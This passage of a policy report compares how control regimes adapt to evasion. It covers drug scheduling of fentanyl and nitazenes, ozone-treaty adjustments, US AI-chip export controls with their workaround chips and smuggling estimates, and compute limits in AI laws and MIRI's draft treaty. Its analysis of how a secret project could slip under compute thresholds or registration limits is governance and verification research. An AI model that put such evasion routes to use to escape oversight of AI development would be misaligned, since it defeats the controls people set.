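The comparison cannot separate the effects of the American and Chinese bans, because the second period includes both the American ban and the first eight months of the Chinese one. During the same time, Mexican groups took over much of the American market with ordinary fentanyl, which they made from ingredients bought largely in China. They had little use for obscure variants and might have dropped them without any ban.

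Deaths did not fall as the number of variants did. In the United States, deaths from overdoses that involved synthetic opioids other than methadone rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 70,000 in 2021. Most involved ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs added ingredients of fentanyl to a separate UN list in 2017, 2022 and 2024, and makers have responded by starting from chemicals that are not on it.

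### The spread of nitazenes

Nitazenes are opioids with a different structure from fentanyl, so a ban on fentanyl's chemical relatives does not cover them. Some are stronger than fentanyl. The EU's drugs agency counted seven new synthetic opioids in Europe in 2023, six of them nitazenes, and another seven in 2024, all nitazenes. In Estonia, nitazenes were involved in nearly half of drug deaths in 2023.

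China's ban probably contributed, because suppliers who lost one product had reason to look for another. But isotonitazene was already on sale in Europe in April 2019, a month before the ban took effect. Its makers may have been reacting to China's promise of December 2018, the American ban or earlier listings, or they may have been trying out a new product. The Taliban's 2022 ban on opium growing later raised fears of a heroin shortage in Europe, which gave dealers there another reason to stock synthetic opioids.

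The nitazenes are also a partial exception to the idea that chemists invent new drugs faster than governments can ban them. A Swiss company developed the family in the 1950s as possible painkillers but never marketed them. The drafters of the 1961 convention knew about the family but put only two of its members on the original schedules, and sellers later revived others from old scientific literature.

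The Commission continued to list nitazenes one at a time, adding ten between 2021 and 2025. Britain adopted a general definition of nitazenes in January 2025, and China did so that July. By then, forensic laboratories were reporting opioids from another family, the orphines.

This record partly supports Costanzi and Koblentz's proposal for the chemical weapons schedules. Controlling whole families of chemicals made it much harder to evade the law by slightly altering a known molecule, but sellers could still switch to another family.

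Some governments have gone further and defined drugs by similarity or effect. An American law of 1986 covers substances "substantially similar" to a listed drug if the seller intends people to consume them. Sellers responded by printing "not for human consumption" on the packets. Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 bans the supply of nearly anything that affects the mind, apart from named exceptions such as alcohol and caffeine. A Home Office review two years later found that shops had largely stopped selling these drugs openly and that street dealers had taken over much of the trade.

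### What speed buys and what it costs

Quick updating worked best for CFCs. Once the parties had agreed on which substances were dangerous, they mainly needed to bring the deadlines forward, and adjustments let them do so within months for every party. Industry had substitutes, and developing countries had money to buy them. A factory that switched from CFCs to HFCs was serving the ozone treaty's purpose, whereas a drug seller who switches to an unlisted opioid defeats the purpose of drug control.

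The switch to HFCs was useful, but it created the climate problem that the Kigali Amendment addresses. The parties took ten years to bring HFCs under control because the rapid-update mechanism covers only limits on substances already listed. Under the drug treaties, the Commission can add a new substance by a vote, but sellers have many others to choose from.

Faster procedures can also bind countries that did not agree to a change. In December 2020 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted by 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis from the 1961 convention's strictest schedule. That vote loosened a control, but the same simple majority could tighten one for more than 180 parties, most of which have no seat on the Commission. The Montreal Protocol gives every party a vote and requires separate majorities of developing countries and of others, so neither group can impose an adjustment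 on the other. The parties are not known to have needed a vote on an adjustment so far. A government that distrusts the others might accept quick changes under the ozone treaty's voting rules but refuse them under those of the drug conventions.

Broad rules burden the people who have to obey them. A chemist can look up a named drug, but may need a lawyer or a specialist to decide whether a new molecule fits a general description. Class-wide bans also cover substances that nobody has tested. American government scientists examined some of fentanyl's relatives and found that a few had little or no opioid effect, yet researchers needed the same licences to study these as to study the dangerous ones. Uncertainty about a substance's legal status is more serious under criminal law, because a court may imprison someone over a substance whose status was unclear when they bought it.

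Unlike states, drug makers never agreed to the conventions. They hide from their own police, and many small sellers can each try something different. A government with a secret weapons programme may spend a decade on one method and cannot change it in a few weeks. Unlike drug sellers, it also has diplomats who can block or delay a new rule. The drug case therefore probably overstates how fast a state would move to something unlisted and understates how well it could resist an update. The CFC-11 case has some of the same limits, because the evidence points to companies breaking Chinese law and nothing public suggests that the government ordered or approved the production.

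### Five years for CFC-11, two for isotonitazene

Unreported CFC-11 emissions began to rise in about 2013, and other governments had usable evidence about five years later, in May 2018. No amendment had to be negotiated or accepted, because the ban already bound China. Emissions returned to their earlier level within about a year and a half of the discovery.

HFCs were never secret, so discovering them did not delay the Kigali Amendment. The amendment still took almost ten years to enter into force after it was first proposed, and nearly eight years later, 22 parties have not accepted it.

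New drugs are usually detected quickly, because sellers advertise them and users turn up in hospital. Adding isotonitazene to the UN list took two years, and the listing then applied to each party to the 1961 convention as soon as it received the notice. China banned fentanyl-type drugs as a class about six years after the deaths in Rhode Island, but only five months after Xi's promise.

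## United States controls on AI chips since 2022

When the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, openly offered slightly different chips that it could still sell there legally. The US government has since changed the technical limits several times, which makes these controls the longest record of a technical rule on AI being revised while its target adapts. The controls are US export law rather than a treaty, China never agreed to them, and they provide for no inspectors in China. Of the responses to the controls, only chip smuggling resembles a secret programme.

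The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls and can put a rule into force before asking for comments. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defends this practice on the grounds that a six-month wait in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

### The A800 and H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its first rule on 7 October 2022, and the chip limits took effect two weeks later. Exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it reached both of two limits, and the bureau would refuse most applications. The first limit was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip performs per second by the length of each operation in bits. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives the example of a chip that performs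 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which just reaches the limit. The second limit was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The rate matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow links delay all of them.

Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, scores 4,992 and exchanges exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it only just met both thresholds for control. A month after the rule came out, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which exchanges data at 400 gigabytes per second. According to Euronews (2022), Nvidia said the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter, so work on it began before the rule or at about the same time. The government had warned Nvidia in August that the A100 and the newer H100 would need licences.

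In March 2023 Nvidia added the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. Its score was about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, but Nvidia could export it without a licence because its data exchange rate was below the limit.

Nvidia announced the chips itself, so there was no delay in discovering them, but the bureau still took until October 2023 to close the gap in its controls. In the meantime, it reviewed 43 public comments and consulted its technical advisers at length. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

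### Performance density and the H20

The revision of 17 October 2023 dropped the test for data exchange. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the bureau believed the chips Nvidia had designed around that test offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Without the test, the A800 and H800 needed licences because their scores were above 4,800.

The bureau also wanted to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. CSET thinks officials would have liked to lower the threshold to 1,600, but that would also have restricted gaming chips and discontinued models. The bureau added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. For some chips below these limits, the exporter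 only had to notify the bureau, which would decide within 25 days whether to require a licence.

For example, a chip with a score of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7 and needs a licence. A chip with the same score and an area of 500 square millimetres has a density of 4.0, and the exporter has to give notice. At 800 square millimetres, the density is 2.5 and neither requirement applies.

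The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* describes the density test as "designed to preempt future workarounds". Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said the density test would capture the A800 and H800. However, dropping the other test was enough to capture both chips.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, went on sale in early 2024. It scores 2,368 and has a density of about 2.9. Exporters had to give notice for chips that scored at least 2,400, or that scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 3.2, so the H20 fell just short of requiring notice under either test.

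Nvidia gave up much more processing power with the H20 than with the A800. The A800 matched the A100's processing speed, whereas the H20 has only about 15 per cent of the H100's score. The H20 still has fast links to other chips, and its memory is faster than the H100's. These features help more when a model is answering users than when developers are training it.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's H20 imports before April 2025 at almost $18 billion, with a combined computing capacity equal to about 220,000 Nvidia H100s. Chinese buyers therefore paid roughly $82,000 for the capacity of one H100, while two of the smuggling cases in the same report involve H100s with a manufacturer's price of about $25,000 each. This comparison somewhat understates the H20's value because it counts only processing and ignores the chip's fast memory.

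### From the H20 ban to the H200 licences

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed an export licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched the speed of the H20's memory or of its links to other chips. In July the government reversed course and said it would grant the licences, but China then restricted imports of the H20. In September Nvidia began shipping a weaker chip, the RTX 6000D, but Chinese regulators told large companies not to buy that either.

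In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same processing score as the H100 and more memory. A January 2026 rule kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and the MI325X, from Nvidia's rival AMD, fall below both limits. Both chips were on sale before the rule, so in this case the government fitted its limits to existing chips.

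The table shows how long each change took, counting from the month in which the government announced it.

| Rule | Technical test | Chip that met it | From rule to chip | From chip to next rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Score of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s | A800, November 2022 | 1 month | 11 months |
| October 2022 | Same | H800, March 2023 | 5 months | 7 months |
| October 2023 | Score of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | H20, about February 2024 | 4 months | 14 months |
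| April 2025 | Memory speed or links of the H20 | RTX 6000D, September 2025 | 5 months | 4 months |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences below a score of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 GB/s | H200, 2024 | Chip came first | – |

Licensed H200 exports to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers, a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff when they passed through the country, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

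According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), the bureau had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by the end of May 2026, but its records carry the note "Approved, not shipped". Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, report that 150,000 of the approved chips were for Tencent, which the Pentagon had put on its list of companies linked to China's military in January 2025. The bureau's head pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

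Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were still negligible in July, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending on 25 October. On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China.

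### Three years to restrict rented chips

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing from a data centre in another country, and until November 2026 American rules generally allowed this. CSET described the gap in 2023 and expected the bureau to deal with it within about a year. The bureau asked for comments on the risk in October 2023.

The BIS rule on remote access to AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026, 37 months later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a combined processing performance score of more than 12 million. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres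 together and can cover chips installed before the rule. The rule also applies to companies from the other countries under an American arms embargo. Companies that already provide such access have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

Companies were renting out computing long before 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had known about the remote-access gap for three years before it issued a rule to address it. But the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a response to "Rapid advancement in cloud computing and SI infrastructure", where SI is the Trump administration's term for AI.

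A better explanation for the delay is that officials doubted their authority and disagreed about using it. The bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and it had supported a bill in Congress to give it that authority. The announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of division within the government.

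The same rule rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that the Biden administration had published in January 2025. The government had never enforced it.

### How many chips smugglers moved

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have entered China illegally. The published estimates all start from known cases and extrapolate.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. It draws on reports by six news outlets and runs a simulation many times with different assumptions about how many smugglers there are and how much they order. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, extended the CNAS figures to 2025.

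Epoch AI, an American research institute, combined two estimates. The first starts from alleged diversions of chips from lawful buyers and adjusts for false reports and undetected cases, giving a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each one handles, giving about 700,000. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the three groups' results in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

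| Estimate | 2024 | 2024 and 2025 together |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement between the CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS. Epoch AI also has to guess what share of smuggling is discovered. Its median guess is about 25 per cent, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

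Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the diverted computing power that Epoch AI lists. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, but in the indictment they state explicitly only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. The other is a press investigation into a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres seem to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

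Few cases have been proved in court. One plea deal covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 in a case involving servers worth $390 million. CNAS blames weak enforcement partly on a lack of money, and calculates that smugglers in three reported cases probably made more than twice the bureau's annual enforcement budget. It recommends software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China, an idea that also appears in proposals for tracking chips under a treaty.

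Trade statistics offer another way to look for smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from one country in 2024 and 2025, while that country recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it, because trade records often disagree for innocent reasons.

Stricter rules can also make smuggling more profitable. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the H20 ban was in force.

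### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is an older way for governments to update export controls together. Its 42 member states keep common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. They include the United States, Japan, most European countries and Russia, but not China. Experts discuss proposals during the year, and the members adopt changes each December if no member objects. Each government then has to write the changes into its own law.

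Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, have agreed on little beyond minor changes, because Russia can block any proposal. By contrast, Russia could only delay the addition of Novichok nerve agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of controlled chemicals, because that treaty allows such changes to pass by a two-thirds vote.

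Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have responded by adopting similar controls separately. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking machines in 2023 after talks with the United States. Spain, France, Britain and Canada put controls on quantum computers and other new technologies into national law in 2023 and 2024. The United States did the same in September 2024 and waived some licence requirements for countries with equivalent rules. A year later, the European Commission added items to the EU's common list that Wassenaar's members had been unable to adopt.

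The Bureau of Industry and Security promised in 2022 to replace its chip controls with multilateral ones if an international group adopted them. The American controls remain in place four years later. Acting alone freed the United States from Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement and let it put new limits into force within weeks, although the first revision still came 12 months after the 2022 rules, in line with Wassenaar's yearly cycle. The United States also needed allies less to control chips than to control chipmaking machines, because it claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

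### Were the rules always a step behind?

The dates support the view that the rules lagged. Nvidia had a compliant chip within one to five months of each restriction up to 2025, and the government took seven to 14 months to respond to the A800, H800 and H20. C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit trade, judges that China has shown a "sustained and adaptive ability" to acquire restricted chips (C4ADS, 2026).

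Rapid invention explains little of this lag. The A800 was a 2020 chip modified to have slower links, and Nvidia had announced the H100, on which the H800 and H20 are based, before the first rule. The bureau set exact thresholds, so a company with good engineers could design a chip to fit just below them. Since 2025, the government has also deliberately loosened some limits, so it is no longer always trying to catch up.

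The controls also appear to have had an effect despite being late. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing capacity at the end of 2025 and about 3 per cent of the world's. This implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, or 9 per cent of the world total, including the smuggled chips. Feith, in an article for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Epoch AI also judged, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, that China's domestic supply was insufficient to train the largest models.

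These figures do not measure how much of the shortage the chip rules caused. Separate controls on chipmaking machines probably explain much of Huawei's low output, and nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without restrictions. Sales of the H20 are better evidence of what the revised limits did. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion of H20s, which have about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power, and they would hardly have done so if H100s had been easy to buy. So the 2023 rule probably reduced China's capacity to train models, whereas the 2022 rule had little effect on buyers of the A800 and H800 beyond slower links between chips.

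Smuggling offset part of that reduction. Epoch AI's central estimate is that chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 provided three times as much computing power as the H20s China had bought before the April ban. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power, and the case that the controls worked would be much weaker.

By late 2026 China's own policy was also limiting supply. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes a CSET researcher as saying China had largely refused H200 deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them, and Beijing has been encouraging companies to buy domestic processors. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong have about as much processing power as all the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025.

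## Limits on computing power in AI laws and draft treaties

American export controls limit how fast a chip may work. Laws and draft treaties on AI models are usually based on the total number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's AI Act adds duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and laws in California and New York start at 10^26. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, would ban training above 10^24.

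Limits on computing power go out of date even if nobody cheats. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so each year a model trained just under the limit can do more. A secret programme could also reach a forbidden level of ability with fewer chips to hide.

### Why the rules count training computation

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains MIRI's draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would rather limit what a model can do. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training.

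Computing power is easier to plan and check. A developer can work out the total number of operations in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the running time. For example, a thousand H100 chips working at 40 per cent of their rated speed perform about 10^24 operations in a month. Leading models need thousands of these expensive, specialised chips.

Training computation can be a misleading measure of danger, though. OpenAI probably used less computing to train GPT-5 than its earlier GPT-4.5, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, including one of doctoral-level science questions. If a legal threshold fell between the amounts used for the two models, the law would cover only GPT-4.5, the weaker one.

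Developers can also improve a model after the main training run, either by training it further, known as post-training, or by letting it do more computing on each answer. California's law and MIRI's draft both count post-training towards their thresholds, but neither counts computing at the time of use, so a model can give better answers without getting closer to the limit.

### How a fixed limit loosens

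Suppose efficiency grows g-fold a year, so that after one year developers need only 1/g as much computing to reach the same ability. After t years, a limit of F operations permits a model that would have needed this much computing at the start:

effective limit = F × g^t

Amending a treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP might take 27 months (2.25 years), as the listing of Novichok did after the Salisbury attack. If efficiency triples each year, the limit becomes about 12 times looser (3^2.25) in that time, and 10^24 FLOP can achieve what would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the limit becomes about 56 times looser. To restore the original strictness, the parties would have to cut the limit to about 8 × 10^22 FLOP in the first case and 2 × 10^22 in the second.

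At these rates, even a short delay in updating a limit would weaken it substantially. Russia's objection delayed the Novichok entries by almost eight months. The same delay would double the effective limit at threefold gains and more than triple it at sixfold gains.

Cheaper hardware is a separate problem because it makes 10^24 operations more affordable without changing what they can achieve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. It also calculates that, with threefold yearly gains in efficiency, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Monitoring therefore has to cover more and more of the world's chips, or start out very broad.

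### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only the main training run. The figure is an average, so it can hide sudden jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress by the paper's estimate.

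Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a central estimate of sixfold. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single score for ability, C, and related it to training computation, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much extra computing raises ability, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computing needed to reach the same score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation were trained in the same way. With an average k of 0.168 and a yearly rise in b of 0.297, the factor is e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

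The estimated yearly gain depends heavily on k. It is four- or fivefold when based on the first two generations of Llama and twentyfold when based on Llama 3.1, a result that Ho and colleagues distrusted but had no strong reason to exclude. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

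MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports even faster gains. Its author measured how quickly the least computing used to reach each level of ability fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's own judgement was 60-fold. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure would lie between 2 and 200.

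These figures are higher partly because they include post-training. They also describe catching up with a level someone else has already reached. A reader commenting on the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on the tests.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports published estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. The table shows how much each central figure would loosen a limit during a 27-month amendment process.

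| Estimate | Yearly gain | Loosening in 27 months |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 12 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 56 times |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 180 times |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 510 times |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 10,000 times |

All of these estimates come from Epoch AI's researchers or use its data, so they are not independent. Few models can be compared over a long period, because developers often keep their training computation secret and tests become too easy within a year or two. Epoch AI also reports a criticism that the true rate of growth could be up to nine times slower than one of these papers suggests. The evidence supports severalfold gains each year, but it is too weak for a treaty to rely on any particular figure.

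### Would a secret group keep pace?

The estimates are for an open industry with huge data centres and thousands of specialists. A secret group would have less hardware for testing ideas and fewer people to think of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only a few hundred of them are critical to progress. If several of those few hundred disappeared to work in a secret laboratory, their colleagues might well notice.

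Some improvements are also worthwhile only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that some advances bring little benefit, or even do harm, in small runs. A group restricted to small runs would miss part of the gain and find it harder to tell which ideas were worth scaling up.

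A treaty might slow the growth in efficiency just by capping computing. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI thinks that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from using a handful of older inventions at ever larger scale. If runs stopped growing, that part of the gain would stop too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* implies gains of only about 2.2-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP, a rate that would make a limit about six times looser in 27 months. However, that figure is extrapolated a long way, from experiments that went no higher than 10^18 FLOP.

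On the other hand, a secret group could at first copy published methods that large companies had already proved at scale, rather than invent its own. Epoch AI also attributes much of the recent progress to better data, and a latecomer can train a model on the output of a stronger one. In an early example, a small model kept 97 per cent of a larger model's ability with about 3 per cent of the training computation. Later, AI systems might do much of the research, which would make a shortage of people matter less.

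A secret group would therefore probably improve quickly while it could copy other people's work and more slowly once it had caught up. Nobody has data on such a group, and a treaty that stopped open research would leave it with less to copy.

### The limits in MIRI's draft

MIRI published its draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states to prevent the development of superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not exist.

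Article IV, on training, lets anyone train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. The article bans training above 10^24 FLOP. It also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP for models that already existed when the treaty took effect, since many of them would have used more than 10^24 FLOP in their original training.

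The upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is low by current standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. They set it below the computing power used for leading models partly to allow for better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 could be trained within the limit after a year. With sixfold annual gains, this would take about seven months.

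The draft also requires owners to register any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so an unregistered cluster could not realistically reach the banned level. But after 27 months of threefold gains a year, the same chips could produce in about two months a model as capable as one that originally required 10^24 operations. With sixfold gains a year, they could do so in about two weeks. The registration limit would have to fall along with the training limit, and inspectors would have to find more sites, including smaller ones.

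For training above 10^22 FLOP, developers may use only the methods on an approved list. List-based rules usually miss new methods, but this one forbids any unlisted method in that range until the treaty's technical body approves it. However, the list is useful only where inspectors can see the code, so a secret project could ignore it.

### Who could change the numbers

The draft lets very few people update its rules quickly. A Director-General heads the technical body and answers to an Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China. If waiting would create a security risk, Article III lets the Director-General immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that owners must register or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and each Council member has a veto. In less urgent cases, the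 technical body can also change definitions and inspection methods, subject to a veto by either country.

Under Article XIV, only the Council can amend the treaty's main text. It does so by consensus, and amendments take effect as soon as it agrees. Other parties can send recommendations, which the Council may ignore. Every party may attend a review conference every three years. A limit left unchanged for those three years would become 27 times looser with threefold yearly gains and 216 times looser with sixfold gains.

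Scher and colleagues argue for keeping the number of deciding governments small. No agreement can work without the United States and China, because they lead in AI, and governments can respond faster when fewer of them have to approve a change. The Council could add members later.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, amending a limit could take a day if the United States and China agreed, and the new limit would bind every party without further ratification. If they disagreed, the old limit would return after 30 days, however many other countries wanted the new one. Members of the chemical weapons treaty could outvote Russia, but parties to MIRI's draft could not outvote China or the United States, even if the country blocking a stricter limit was running the secret programme.

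The other parties would have to obey limits they had no vote on. To leave, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Brazil and Egypt have refused the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which requires much less, so some governments would probably refuse to join. The draft would then rely on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

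Under Article XIII, the technical body can test the models that developers train with approval to see what a given amount of computing now achieves. The Director-General could use the results to adjust the limits instead of choosing between published estimates of efficiency. But the tests would not reveal methods known only to a secret group.

### Forbidding research that saves computing

MIRI's draft also tries to prevent gains in efficiency. Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on more efficient AI chips and on training methods that developers could use to evade the limits. The technical body decides which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities.

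Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend this one, arguing that limits on computing would fail without it. If the computing needed for a dangerous model fell by a factor of three every year, ordinary home computers would eventually be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, or should try. They also worry that another sudden advance like the transformer could weaken the treaty with little warning, and that entirely different kinds of AI might need far less computing.

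Even a partly effective ban might help considerably. If it cut yearly gains from threefold to 1.5-fold, a limit would become about 2.5 times looser over 27 months, instead of 12 times looser.

It is much less certain that a ban could have that effect. Article VIII is a purpose-based rule and has the weaknesses of other such rules. A new way of arranging a calculation may help with general-purpose AI or only with weather forecasting, depending on who uses it next. A new technique can fit in a short document, and some research needs only a few people and ordinary computers, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They propose interviewing researchers, placing auditors in high-risk organisations and protecting whistleblowers. These measures would place heavy burdens on scientists who have done nothing wrong, and Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse some of these powers.

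### A definition revised after five months

MIRI has already had to correct its draft, which at first measured a cluster of chips only by its processing power. In April 2026, five months after publishing the draft, MIRI reported in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that this might let someone train a large model on unregistered chips. Under the revised definition, owners must register a cluster if it exceeds either the processing power or the memory (1,280 gigabytes) of 16 H100s.

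MIRI claims that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model on unregistered hardware and makes the attempt much easier to detect. Both claims rest on a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. MIRI had not yet published the full research when it announced the change, so outsiders could not check its claim that the gap is closed. The stricter test will also affect more legitimate owners over time, because newer chips tend to have more memory and fewer will fit under the limit.

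The gap came from a mistake in the definition rather than a new invention. The drafters had long known about the risk and had tried to define the rule's scope so that it caught dangerous clusters without affecting ordinary people, but a colleague who later studied the problem in more depth found that they had set it wrongly. The activity itself was forbidden from the start, as Iraq's enrichment was, and only the rule for helping inspectors notice it was too narrow.

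MIRI revised its definition in five months, while the US government took 12 months to revise its first chip rule, but MIRI had nobody to negotiate with. Under a real treaty, chip owners would have bought equipment to suit the old definition, and some governments would have defended it. A country that found the gap first would also have had a strong reason not to disclose it.

### Changing the threshold in Europe, California and New York

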